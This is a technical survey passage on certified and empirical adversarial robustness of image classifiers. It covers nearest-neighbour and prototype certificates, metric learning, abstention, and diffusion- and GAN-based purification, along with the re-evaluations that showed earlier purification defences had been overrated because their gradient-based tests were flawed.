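*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) credits this kind of certificate to Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, who proved it for distances that come from a norm or seminorm. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) show that the proof needs little more than the triangle inequality, so it also covers learned measures of image similarity. However, the limit on the adversary's perturbation must use the same distance as the classifier.

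The certified radius can be far smaller than the robust radius. Suppose the examples (1, 0) and (−1, 0) belong to different classes, and both the classifier and the adversary use Euclidean distance. The input (1, 3) is at distances 3 and 3.61 from the two examples, so its certified radius is 0.30. The boundary is the vertical axis, so its robust radius is 1. The two differ because the certificate allows for a perturbation that moves directly away from one example and directly towards the other, and no direction does both here.

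### Voronoi cells

Euclidean distance allows an exact calculation, even against an L-infinity adversary. The points equally far from two examples p and q form a hyperplane with weights p − q, halfway between them. For that pair, it is the Euclidean max-margin classifier. The exact test gives the L-infinity distance from an input x on p's side to this hyperplane:

(‖x − q‖₂² − ‖x − p‖₂²) / (2‖p − q‖₁).

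For the point a in the two-point example, this is 0.183, the radius of w = a. A nearest-neighbour step with Euclidean distance therefore has the same weakness as the Euclidean margin. With L1 distance, the radius falls to 0.109. The L1, Euclidean and L-infinity rules have the same radii as the solutions of sign descent, gradient descent and coordinate descent, respectively.

With more examples, each has a Voronoi cell, the set of inputs closer to it than to any other example. Under Euclidean distance, the cell is a polyhedron whose faces lie on the hyperplanes halfway between its example and others. The adversary has to reach the cell of an example from another class, and the nearest point of that cell may be a corner where several faces meet.

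Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, compute the exact radius without constructing the cells, because constructing them would take time exponential in the number of dimensions. For each other-class example q, they find the smallest perturbation δ that brings x + δ at least as close to q as to every example of the correct class. The squared length of x + δ appears on both sides of each comparison and cancels, so every condition is linear in δ. For an L-infinity adversary, each search is a linear program that minimises v subject to these conditions and |δᵢ| ≤ v for every coordinate i. The smallest v over all q is the robust radius. For a Euclidean adversary, each search is a quadratic program.

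This corrected an earlier claim that the smallest perturbation always points straight at an example of another class. In the case above, moving (1, 3) straight towards (−1, 0) reaches the boundary after a distance of 1.80, while moving it horizontally reaches the boundary after a distance of only 1.

MNIST has about 54,000 other-class examples for each digit, but most of their quadratic programs don't need to be solved. A perturbation must cross the halfway hyperplane between q and each same-class example to enter the cell of q. The largest of these hyperplane distances is therefore a lower bound for q, and Wang, Liu and colleagues skip q if its bound exceeds the size of the smallest attack found so far. On average, they had to solve 2.53 quadratic programs per digit. The smallest lower bound over all q is also a robustness certificate that takes little compute. For 100 test digits and a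 Euclidean adversary, this certificate averaged 1.37, while the exact radius averaged 1.49 and an attack that moves straight towards a nearby example averaged 1.85.

For L-infinity perturbations of 0.1, 1-NN with Euclidean distance had an exact robust error of 27.1% on MNIST and a clean error of 3.4%. A small convolutional network had a clean error of 1.1%, but attacks raised its error to 81.7%, and a verifier could not certify any of its answers. 1-NN would compare less well with networks trained for verification, which do much better. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, 1-NN had a clean error of 23.5% and a robust error of 78.3%, only slightly better than the network's 81.9% under attack.

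The same approach does not work for a classifier that uses L-infinity distance. Voráček and Hein prove that its exact radius is NP-hard to compute. The boundary between two examples is no longer flat, and it can even have thickness. With the examples (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the point (0.5, 5) is at L-infinity distance 5 from both, and so is every point near it at the same height. The exact radius can be computed in polynomial time for the Euclidean rule, but only a lower bound is easy to compute for the L-infinity rule, which matches the adversary.

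### Separated points and separated hulls

A nearest-neighbour step can handle classes that no linear classifier can separate. For example, suppose the positive training examples are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negative ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The four points form a square with each class on one diagonal, and the diagonals cross, so no line separates the classes. But each example is at L-infinity distance 2 from the nearest example of the opposite class, so the L-infinity rule has a radius of 1, half that distance, at every corner.

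If D is the smallest L-infinity distance between training examples with different labels, the L-infinity nearest-neighbour rule has a robust radius of at least D/2 on every training example. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius on all of them. The midpoint of the closest pair with different labels is within D/2 of both examples, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for one of them, so that example has a robust radius of at most D/2. A linear classifier can reach only half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes, which is zero for the square.

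By this measure, real images of different classes are far enough apart for robust classification. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) compared the distances between such images with the usual attack budgets on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, and a subset of ImageNet. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the separation was 3 to 7 times the budget. It was more than twice the budget both among training images and between test and training images. For the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the 3-to-7 range would put images of different classes at least 24/255 to 56/255 apart, which allows a radius of 12/255 to 28/255.

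*OCCAM* (2024) reports that the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet are also typically separated under L1, L2 and L-infinity distance. However, these distances are between features computed by trained networks, so they do not translate into a perturbation budget for pixels.

These measurements show that overlap between classes does not explain the poor robust accuracy of current CIFAR-10 classifiers. But they cover only a finite set of images, and a classifier may still have to memorise those images to classify them all correctly under attack.

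### The decision axis

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes how the nearest-neighbour boundary approaches the "decision axis" as the training sample becomes denser. The paper models each class as a manifold, a smooth set such as a curve or surface, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The decision axis is the set of points whose nearest points on the manifolds belong to two or more classes. It generalises the maximum-margin hyperplane to curved classes. For two circles of equal size side by side, the Euclidean decision axis is the maximum-margin line.

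Each norm has its own decision axis. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show how far apart two of them can be with one class on a sphere of radius r₁ and the other on a larger sphere of radius r₂ with the same centre. The Euclidean decision axis is the sphere halfway between them. To find a point of the L-infinity axis, place a cube with one face touching the top of the inner sphere, and enlarge it until its far corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then equally far from both classes in L-infinity distance. If this distance is Δ, a far corner has one coordinate equal to r₁ + 2Δ and d − 1 coordinates equal to ±Δ, so

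(r₁ + 2Δ)² + (d − 1)Δ² = r₂².

With r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 2, solving for Δ gives 0.15 in 100 dimensions and 0.017 in 10,000. The Euclidean distance from the inner sphere to the L-infinity axis is at most Δ, while the distance to the Euclidean axis is 0.5 in every dimension. A classifier that learns the L-infinity axis therefore becomes very vulnerable to Euclidean perturbations as the dimension grows.

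The paper uses this to answer a criticism of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks. The network's accuracy fell to 35% under Euclidean attacks, which Schott and colleagues called overfitting to the L-infinity metric. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network did what it was trained to do, and that no single boundary can be optimal in every norm.

The spheres alone don't prove that last claim. In 100 dimensions, the halfway sphere withstands every L-infinity perturbation smaller than 0.05. No classifier can guarantee more, because the two classes come within L-infinity distance 0.1 of each other along the diagonals. So the Euclidean axis has the largest possible worst-case radius under both norms.

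The two-point example supports the claim. A classifier with an L-infinity radius of 1 around both a and −a must label (−0.001, 0.1, …, 0.1) negative, because this point is within L-infinity distance 1 of −a. But the point's Euclidean distance from a is only about 1, so the classifier cannot reach the best Euclidean radius of 1.41.

### How densely the examples must cover a class

Let R be the distance from the classes to the decision axis. Points of different classes are then at least 2R apart, so a clean input has o ≥ 2R. By the certificate, it withstands budget ε if its nearest same-class example is closer than 2(R − ε). This is essentially the sampling condition that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove for nearest neighbours.

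They compare 1-NN with a simple model of adversarial training, a classifier that is correct inside a ball of radius R around each training example and may do anything elsewhere. A perturbed input is guaranteed to fall inside one of these balls only if some same-class example is within R − ε of the clean input. 1-NN thus tolerates gaps twice as wide. Covering a k-dimensional set with gaps half as wide takes about 2ᵏ times as many examples. For two flat parallel classes and a Euclidean adversary, the ball-based classifier needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as 1-NN, or about 1,000 times as many when k is 20.

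This is because the Voronoi cells of a dense sample stretch far in the directions perpendicular to the class, which is where most perturbations point. Balls have the same width in every direction and leave most of that space uncovered. The model understates how well adversarial training works, though, because a real network does not behave arbitrarily between its training examples. 1-NN also still needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with k.

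For photographs, this requirement is the main obstacle. The separation measurements concern o, but the certificate depends on o − s. Suppose a CIFAR-10 test image is 24/255 from the nearest training image of another class. To certify it at 8/255, the training set must contain an image of the same class that differs from it by less than 8/255 in all 3,072 values. If o is 56/255, s must be less than 40/255. Two different photographs of dogs almost never agree that closely in every pixel, because a shift of a few pixels or a different background changes some values completely. Most test images have a larger o than the closest pair in the data set, but they also have a larger s.

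L-infinity distance is a particularly poor measure of image similarity because it depends only on the single most different pixel. In the extreme case, the Bernoulli model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, so any two different inputs are at L-infinity distance 2. The L-infinity nearest-neighbour rule has the best possible radius of 1 on its training examples, but every new input is equally far from all of them, so the distances give no information about its label.

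Euclidean distance works well for classifying clean inputs in the same model, because it counts how many coordinates disagree. With 10,000 coordinates, τ = 0.1 and one example per class, the Euclidean nearest-neighbour rule has a clean error below one in ten million. But this rule is another linear classifier trained on very few examples, and it is fragile, with a typical L-infinity radius of only 0.077. The distance that gives the best certificate on the training set is useless for new inputs here.

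On real photographs, even Euclidean distance between raw pixels gives poor accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues note that 1-NN has a high clean error on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and is not competitive with networks. A model by Saralajew and colleagues that compares CIFAR-10 images with 1,280 learned examples under Euclidean distance classified only 48.6% of the test images correctly (reported by Voráček and Hein), and a certificate would have no value for the rest.

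### More neighbours

Nearest-neighbour classifiers often take a majority vote among the k nearest examples. How this vote affects robustness depends on whether the classes overlap. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) showed that for every fixed k, the robust radius shrinks to zero as the training set grows at points where both labels have positive probability. Their result uses Euclidean distance and assumes mild continuity conditions.

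For example, if 10% of labels are wrong at random and k = 3, at least two of the three votes are wrong in about 2.8% of neighbourhoods. In a dense training set, one of these neighbourhoods lies arbitrarily close to any input, so a tiny perturbation can reach it. Accuracy does not measure this weakness. By a classical result, 1-NN is 82% accurate in the limit with the same label noise, although its robustness radius goes to zero.

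A large enough k removes the weakness. If k is at least of order √(dn ln n), where n is the number of training examples, then with high probability the vote is close to its expected value in every ball at once. The radius then approaches that of the best possible classifier for the distribution. But for MNIST, with 784 pixels and 60,000 examples, √(dn ln n) is about 23,000, while each digit has only about 6,000 examples. The paper leaves open whether robustness requires such a large k.

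Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri propose cleaning the training set and then classifying with a single nearest neighbour (1-NN). Their method first marks examples whose labels match a clear local majority and agree with the confident labels of all examples within a distance r. It keeps every marked example and removes as few others as possible so that no two remaining examples with different labels are within r of each other. In tests on three data sets, 1-NN on the cleaned set was about as robust as, or more robust than, ordinary and adversarially trained versions.

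The simple certificate also extends to voting among the k nearest examples. Suppose there are two classes, k is odd, and m = (k + 1)/2, and let s and o now be the distances to the m-th nearest example of the same class and of the other class. The vote changes only if at least m of the k nearest examples are from the other class. But while s + ε < o − ε, at least m same-class examples are closer than the m-th other-class example, so the k nearest would have to include at least 2m = k + 1 examples, which is impossible. The radius (o − s)/2 is therefore valid.

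Wang, Liu and colleagues derive a tighter bound from the halfway hyperplanes. On MNIST 0s and 8s, their certified Euclidean radius fell slightly from 2.27 to 2.18 as k rose from 1 to 9, while the perturbations their best attack found grew from 2.49 to 3.79. Voting probably makes the classifier more robust, but the gap between the two bounds is too wide to tell by how much.

### Prototypes

A classifier can also learn the points it compares inputs with, called prototypes. It gives each input the label of the nearest prototype. Kohonen's learning vector quantization is the original method of this kind. A Euclidean classifier with one prototype per class is linear, while one that uses every training example as a prototype is 1-NN. Between these extremes, the number of prototypes controls how many linear pieces the boundary has.

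All the certificates above apply to prototypes without change. Voráček and Hein train the prototypes to increase the average certified radius given by the halfway-hyperplane bound, with a cap so that a few easy examples cannot dominate. They also limit perturbed pixels to values between 0 and 1, which enlarges the certificates.

On MNIST with 4,000 Euclidean prototypes and a Euclidean adversary, the half-difference certificate gave an average radius of 0.39 and the hyperplane bound gave 1.96, while the exact radius averaged 1.99. Saralajew and colleagues had certified 34.4% of test digits for their own Euclidean model at a radius of 1.58, but the exact calculation showed that 67.1% were robust. For prototypes with L-infinity distance and an L-infinity adversary, the choice of bound made little difference (0.355 versus 0.362).

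The table gives clean and certified accuracy on MNIST against L-infinity perturbations. The last row shows a network trained for verification with interval bounds and a linear relaxation.

| Classifier | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN, Euclidean distance | 96.9% | 78.3% | – | – |
| Voráček and Hein, Euclidean distance | 97.3% | 85.8% | – | – |
| Voráček and Hein, L-infinity distance | 94.7% | 91.2% | 78.7% | 65.6% |
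| Saralajew and colleagues, L-infinity distance | 96.3% | 93.5% | 80.8% | 61.3% |
| CROWN-IBP network | 98.2% | – | 93.0% | 87.4% |

Learned prototypes give higher clean and certified accuracy than 1-NN. Using the same distance for the classifier as for the adversary adds another 5 to 8 points at ε = 0.1. Learned prototypes also avoid the worst problem of L-infinity distance, since training can give uninformative pixels intermediate grey values that are never very far from those in any image. But the certified network is clearly better at the larger budgets, even on a data set that suits nearest-neighbour methods.

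### A learned distance

If raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison, a system can first apply a linear map G to the images. The distance between x and p is then the Euclidean length of G(x − p), known as a Mahalanobis distance. The boundary between two examples p and q is still a hyperplane, with effective weights GᵀG(p − q) on the original input, so the exact test applies as it did for linear projections.

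In the two-point example, a map that keeps only the first coordinate raises the L-infinity radius of the Euclidean rule from 0.183 to 1. A map that multiplies each weak coordinate by 10, so that all coordinates separate the classes equally strongly, lowers the radius to 0.101. A learned distance can therefore raise or lower the radius, depending on which coordinates it enlarges.

Metric learning methods that aim only at clean accuracy often reduce robustness. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested several against Euclidean perturbations in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*. On MNIST, plain Euclidean distance had a clean error of 3.3% and a robust error of 27.4% at radius 1. Neighbourhood components analysis reduced the clean error to 2.5% but raised the robust error to 45.2%. Large margin nearest neighbour had a clean error of 3.2% but a robust error of 99.9%. The margin in its name is between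 distances measured after the learned map is applied, and it does not limit how much the map can magnify a perturbation of the input.

The paper's method maximises a certified radius measured before the map. It reached a clean error of 2.4% and a robust error of 22.2%. For 1-NN on MNIST, it had lower robust errors than the alternatives at every positive radius tested. The same approach could use the L1 norm of the effective weights to train against an L-infinity adversary, but the experiments cover only Euclidean perturbations.

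Photographs need a nonlinear transformation. Voráček and Hein learned prototypes for CIFAR-10 under LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the internal features of a trained network. Clean accuracy rose to 80.3%, and they certified 40.5% of the test images at an LPIPS radius where attacks had reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 9.8%. But the certificate limits the LPIPS distance, not the change in each pixel. Under L-infinity attacks, accuracy fell to 23% at 2/255 and to zero at 8/255. A small pixel perturbation can produce a large LPIPS distance, so the LPIPS certificate gives no useful guarantee under L-infinity.

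### Refusing to answer

A nearest-neighbour classifier can easily recognise an input that resembles none of its examples. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies a rule that returns the label of the nearest example if that example is within a threshold t, and otherwise answers "don't know".

When the budget and the distance are both L-infinity, the triangle inequality again limits the adversary. To cause a wrong label, the adversary must move the input within t of an other-class example, which is impossible while ε < o − t. This guarantee doesn't depend on s, so well-separated classes are enough to prevent wrong labels. The adversary may still force the rule to abstain, but only if ε ≥ t − s. When t is halfway between s and o, both limits equal (o − s)/2, the certified radius without abstention.

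A smaller threshold protects better against errors but causes more abstentions. For a CIFAR-10 image with o = 24/255 and a threshold of 10/255, no perturbation of 8/255 can produce a wrong label. However, the rule returns a label for the clean image only if some training image matches it to within 10/255 in every pixel, so it would abstain on most new photographs.

Balcan and colleagues prove a stronger advantage against a different adversary, which can move a network's feature vector any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. This models networks in which a small input change causes a large, poorly controlled change in the features. Without abstention, at least one class is vulnerable with a probability of nearly one half or more, however well the classes are separated. The classifier must label every point, and some label covers at most half of any very large ball,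 so a long move in a random direction often ends in the wrong region.

With a threshold, wrong answers occur only in small balls around the training examples, and a random line rarely hits one. If a ball's radius is half its distance from the input, then in 100 dimensions fewer than one direction in 10³⁰ points at it. The probability of a forced error therefore falls exponentially with the number of feature dimensions that the adversary does not control. This protection depends on the directions being random, but an L-infinity adversary who knows the network chooses the direction and can aim the features at the nearest ball of another class if a perturbation within the budget reaches it.

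## Projections learned from data, and how they are tested

Nearest-neighbour steps fail on photographs because a training set rarely contains a close match for a new image. A generative model can produce images that are not in the training set, so its outputs cover each class more densely. Adversarial purification uses such a model as a projection step before an ordinary classifier. These defences often showed high accuracy under attack in their first tests, but other researchers usually found much lower accuracy in later tests.

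### Searching a generator's outputs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a short vector z of random numbers into an image, and the other network tries to tell these images from real ones. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, use the generator's outputs as the target set of a projection. Given an input x, their method

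1. draws R random starting vectors;
2. takes L gradient descent steps from each of them to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖₂²;
3. passes the closest image it found to the classifier.

With the projection step (L = 200, R = 10), four MNIST classifiers had 95.6% to 98.9% accuracy under a one-step attack at ε = 0.3, compared with 2.2% to 33.1% without it.

The two-epsilon bound requires an exact nearest point in L-infinity distance, whereas Defense-GAN minimises Euclidean distance. Its search can also get stuck at a poor match, which is why the number of random starts had a large effect on accuracy. The bound also assumes that clean inputs lie in the target set. Samangouei and colleagues cite a proof that the distance from a real image to the generator's closest output shrinks to zero on average, but the proof holds only if the generator has enough capacity and its training converges to the true distribution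 of images.

Finally, the classifier has to be right on every generated image near the clean input, and training the generator does nothing to ensure this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found images within the generator's range that closely resemble a clean digit but are misclassified. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) describes the same weakness as pairs of generator outputs that lie close together but receive different labels. This can happen even when the digit classes do not overlap. Projection cannot correct these errors because the misclassified images are already in the target set, so it leaves them unchanged.

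An exact projection would return all such images unchanged, so in principle its accuracy is 0%. Defense-GAN's inexact search moved some of them to images that were classified correctly, and the best attack that Athalye and colleagues built succeeded on 45% of digits, leaving 55% accuracy. That result is for a Euclidean budget, so it does not directly correct the original L-infinity figures. Samangouei and colleagues had already seen that too many search steps lowered accuracy under attack. A closer match to the perturbed image reproduces part of the perturbation, so a more exact projection can be a worse defence.

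### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove Gaussian noise from images at many noise levels. People mostly use it to generate pictures from pure noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start from the perturbed image instead. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Replace x by √α·x + √(1 − α)·n, where n is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 as the chosen noise level t* rises.
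2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to zero. Each small step removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result.

On CIFAR-10, t* = 0.1 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 43/255 per pixel, more than five times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The noise should be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough that the classifier can still recognize the object.

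Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to the distribution of clean ones. The theorem compares the two distributions without using labels. If an adversary swapped a and −a in the two-point example, the distributions would be identical and every label would be wrong. A second theorem bounds the Euclidean distance between the purified image and the clean one by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the noise term alone is about 14, while an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. The bound is smallest with no purification, so it cannot explain why purification would help.

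Measurements also show that the step does not return the clean image. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and measured their distance from the originals before and after purification. The average L-infinity distance rose from 0.031 to 0.316 and the Euclidean distance from 1.08 to 3.64. If the clean images had been in the target set, an exact L-infinity projection of the attacked images would have stayed within 0.063 of them.

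A purified image can be far from the original and still get the right label if the perturbation has little effect on the purified image. When Yuezhang and Wei fixed the diffusion model's random draws, purification shrank a cloud of randomly perturbed copies from a Euclidean radius of 1.00 to 0.24. They find that this shrinkage predicts how much robustness remains with the draws fixed. However, it is an average over random perturbations, and the worst perturbation may shrink much less. In the two-point example, Euclidean projection onto the line through a and −a shrinks random perturbations by a factor of 10 but shortens the worst one by only 23%.

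### A perfect diffusion model of the two points

Suppose a diffusion model has learned the two-point example perfectly. It adds noise with standard deviation σ to x, which gives x̃, and then replaces x̃ by the average of the two clean points, weighted by how likely each is to have produced x̃. This average is

a · tanh(a·x̃/σ²),

where tanh runs from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its argument. Every classifier that labels a correctly therefore outputs the sign of a·x̃. The noise raises a·x̃ as often as it lowers it, so the most frequent label is the sign of a·x.

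This is the Euclidean max-margin classifier again. Like Euclidean projection onto the line through a and −a, the purifier gives all these classifiers the same L-infinity radius, 0.183. Running the full reverse process in small random steps gives the same majority label. A better generative model would not help, because this one already represents the data exactly. The Gaussian noise limits the radius because it makes the model's weighting of evidence depend on Euclidean distance.

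### Why the tests mislead

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Athalye and colleagues name three features of a defence that can make this gradient useless without making the classifier robust. The first is an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding, or a numerical problem that corrupts the gradient. The second is a random step, which gives a different gradient on every run. The third is a very long computation, such as 200 search steps or 100 denoising steps, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

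The numerical problem arises with the perfect purifier at σ = 0.25, where the argument of tanh at the point a is about 32. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(32) rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient is zero, so a gradient-based test at ε = 0.2 would almost always fail to find a perturbation that changes the label and would report 100% accuracy. Under the worst perturbation of that size, the label is actually correct in only about 30% of runs.

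Testers often get around a missing gradient by treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. Whether this works can depend on the classifier behind the purifier. For w = a, the approximation gives the right direction. For w = (1, 0, …, 0), it misses the 99 weak coordinates through which the purifier is vulnerable, so the measured accuracy is again almost perfect.

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of a flawed test, including a one-step attack that beats an attack with many steps, random search that succeeds where the gradient fails, and accuracy that stays above zero under an unlimited perturbation budget. Defense-GAN's own results may reflect a flawed test. Under a one-step attack, one classifier's accuracy rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200. Samangouei and colleagues took this as a gain in robustness against gradient-based attacks, but a longer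 search also makes the gradient harder to compute.

### What re-evaluations found

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

Five years later, Lee and Kim (2023) made a similar correction to results for diffusion purifiers in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They computed gradients directly through each defence. When the full computation did not fit in memory, they used a version with fewer denoising steps. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks of about 8/255. The first two rows come from the 2018 re-evaluation and the others from 2023.

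| Defence | What it does to the input | Earlier test | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | moves it to a more probable image nearby | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel into a string of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| DISCO | predicts clean pixel values from local features | 47.2% | 0% |
| ADP | denoises it with a score-based model | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | applies diffusion while keeping it close to the input | 75.6% | 24.1% |
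| DiffPure | applies diffusion | 70.6% | 46.8% |

Much of DiffPure's drop in accuracy came from changing only how the gradient was computed. Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving another differential equation to recover the gradient, but is only as accurate as its solver. With the same kind of attack, Lee and Kim measured 74.4% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with direct ones. AutoAttack, the standard test for ordinary networks, left 63.6% accuracy even with direct gradients, so it is too weak for this random defence. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a different purifier, re-tested DiffPure with 100 denoising steps and obtained 45.8%. Because this is close to Lee and Kim's result, about 46% is a fairly credible upper bound on DiffPure's accuracy under attack.

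Some steps reduced accuracy under attack. SODEF, which processes features with a differential equation designed to be stable, seemed to raise an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 53.7% to 57.8%, but an attack using direct gradients reduced it to 49.3%. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure improved adversarially trained classifiers, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. The network they tested had 69.0% accuracy under attack by itself, 58.2% with a moderate amount of diffusion, and 53.0% with a larger amount. An adversarially trained network is already robust near the clean image, and diffusion moves its input away from there.

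### Better models or more randomness

Better generative models seem to make better purifiers. Nie and colleagues compared several on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, at ε = 16/255. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses, accuracy under attack was 0% with a variational autoencoder, 10.8% with a search through a GAN's outputs, 75.0% with a GAN and a trained encoder, and up to 90.6% with diffusion. *Purify++* (2023) reports further gains from a newer diffusion model, a more accurate numerical method and a tuned amount of randomness.

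The portrait comparison does not establish the ranking, though, because it used approximate gradients. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of test gave DiffPure 81% robust accuracy, while direct gradients gave 47%. The comparison also does not show that a more faithful reconstruction is safer, since the autoencoder had the highest clean accuracy of the group, 99.4%, and no robustness. GDMP shows the same trade-off under the stronger direct-gradient test. When Lee and Kim removed the part that keeps the output close to the input, clean accuracy was 87.7% and robust accuracy was 38.4%. When they made GDMP preserve the input's visual structure, clean accuracy rose to 93.8% and robust accuracy fell to 6.9%. On CIFAR-10, Yuezhang and Wei found no consistent relation between robustness and FID, a common measure of how closely a set of generated images matches real ones.

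The rival explanation is that most of the robustness comes from randomness. In DiffPure's experiments, replacing the random reverse process with a deterministic one lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that averaging the gradient over ten random draws instead of using one cut DiffPure's accuracy from 69.0% to 56.0%, so testing with a single draw overstates robustness. They also tested two diffusion purifiers against an adversary who knows every random number in advance, and both lost most of their robustness. Yuezhang and Wei report 16.8% accuracy in this kind of test.

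*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes instead that denoising provides most of DiffPure's protection. Robustness was 67% with a fixed noise pattern, compared with 88% with random noise. But 88% is nearly twice the robustness measured in the stronger tests at 8/255. The attack was probably weaker or the budget smaller, and a weak attack would overstate the fixed version's robustness too.

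The evidence so far suggests that randomness explains more of DiffPure's measured accuracy than denoising does. Denoising still contributes something, because DiffPure keeps 16.8% accuracy at 8/255 even when the adversary knows all the random draws, while an ordinary network keeps almost none. Users should expect accuracy above 16.8% unless the seed leaks, since an adversary usually cannot predict fresh random numbers.

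Protection that relies on randomness also weakens when an adversary can submit the same image repeatedly. In the two-point example with the perfect purifier and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of 0.15 is below the radius of 0.183, so the majority label is still correct. But a single run gives the wrong label about 16% of the time, and at least one of ten runs is wrong about 82% of the time. A majority vote over many runs solves this but takes many times the computation.

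### Recent tests and adversarial training

Adversarial training is the natural comparison because it also aims for accuracy under attack rather than a proof of robustness. The table gives the results Lee and Kim collected, including those for their own purifier, which runs eight rounds of diffusion with gradually increasing noise.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
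| DiffPure | 46.8% | 34.3% | 38.7% |
| Eight rounds of diffusion | 55.8% | 49.7% | 42.2% |
| Best adversarially trained network | 66.0% | 60.9% | 39.1% |

With a larger classifier on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network reached 70.0% and the eight-round purifier reached 56.9%. Purification scored higher only on ImageNet, where the attack on purifiers ran for 20 iterations instead of 200.

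The ImageNet result in the table now looks doubtful. Lee and Kim reported 42.15% accuracy at 4/255 for a diffusion purifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran a limited attack on the same purifier at 8/255 and estimates a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 iterations. Part of the drop comes from the doubled budget, and another part probably comes from chance, because the purifier sometimes causes errors on images that the classifier usually gets right. A different attack in the same study, also at 8/255, left accuracy at 69%, so testing with that attack alone would have made the purifier look nearly immune.

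Several papers since 2025 claim better results for their purifiers. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports outperforming the other methods it tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *NADD* (2026) reports outperforming other diffusion purifiers and being competitive with adversarial training under PGD, while using one round of diffusion instead of eight. The developers made these measurements themselves, and stronger tests have lowered earlier results of this kind by 20 to 50 points.

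Such claims are hard to check because testing them takes so much computation. A test like the one in *ADBM* takes 200 attack steps, averages 20 random draws at each step and follows every draw through up to 100 denoising steps. That is up to 400,000 passes through the diffusion network for one image, each with its gradient. Researchers therefore run smaller tests. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) and *MANI-Pure* (2025) both measure robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images, which leaves a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. *Divide and Conquer* also cuts the attack to 20 iterations on ImageNet, and the frequency-domain paper halves the number of iterations where the full attack would take too much computation. *MANI-Pure* uses 4/255 on ImageNet, so its results there are weak evidence about robustness at 8/255.

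Purification has one practical advantage, which is that it needs no training against a particular norm, so one purifier can be used with any classifier and against several kinds of perturbation. Nie and colleagues reported 70.9% accuracy for DiffPure at a Euclidean budget of 1, compared with 19.2% for a network trained on L-infinity attacks. The 70.9% comes from the same adjoint gradients as the other original figures and is probably too high, but the gap is large.

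Diffusion models can also help adversarial training by generating extra training images. The network with the 66.0% result in the table was trained with generated data. This use improves the classifier before deployment and adds no random or deep step that a tester must work through.

### Certificates from denoising

A diffusion model can also help prove that a classifier is robust. Denoised smoothing is randomized smoothing with a denoiser that cleans each noisy copy of the input before the network classifies it. According to Yuezhang and Wei, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser and obtained non-trivial certified robustness.

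The proof treats the denoiser and the network behind it as a single base classifier. It does not require the denoiser to find a nearest point, the clean image to lie on a target set, or the classes to be well separated. A poor denoiser causes more wrong votes, which shrinks the certified radius but cannot make the certificate false. The best argument for better generative models is that any gain appears in a proven bound and does not depend on how hard a tester searched for attacks.

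The certificate holds in the Euclidean norm, so converting it to L-infinity distance divides the radius by √d. At DiffPure's usual noise level on CIFAR-10, σ is about 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and a certificate based on 100,000 noisy copies could cover an L-infinity radius of at most about 3/255. Certifying 8/255 would require at least 2.7 times as much noise, and the denoiser would have to recover nearly every image from that noise well enough for it to be classified correctly.
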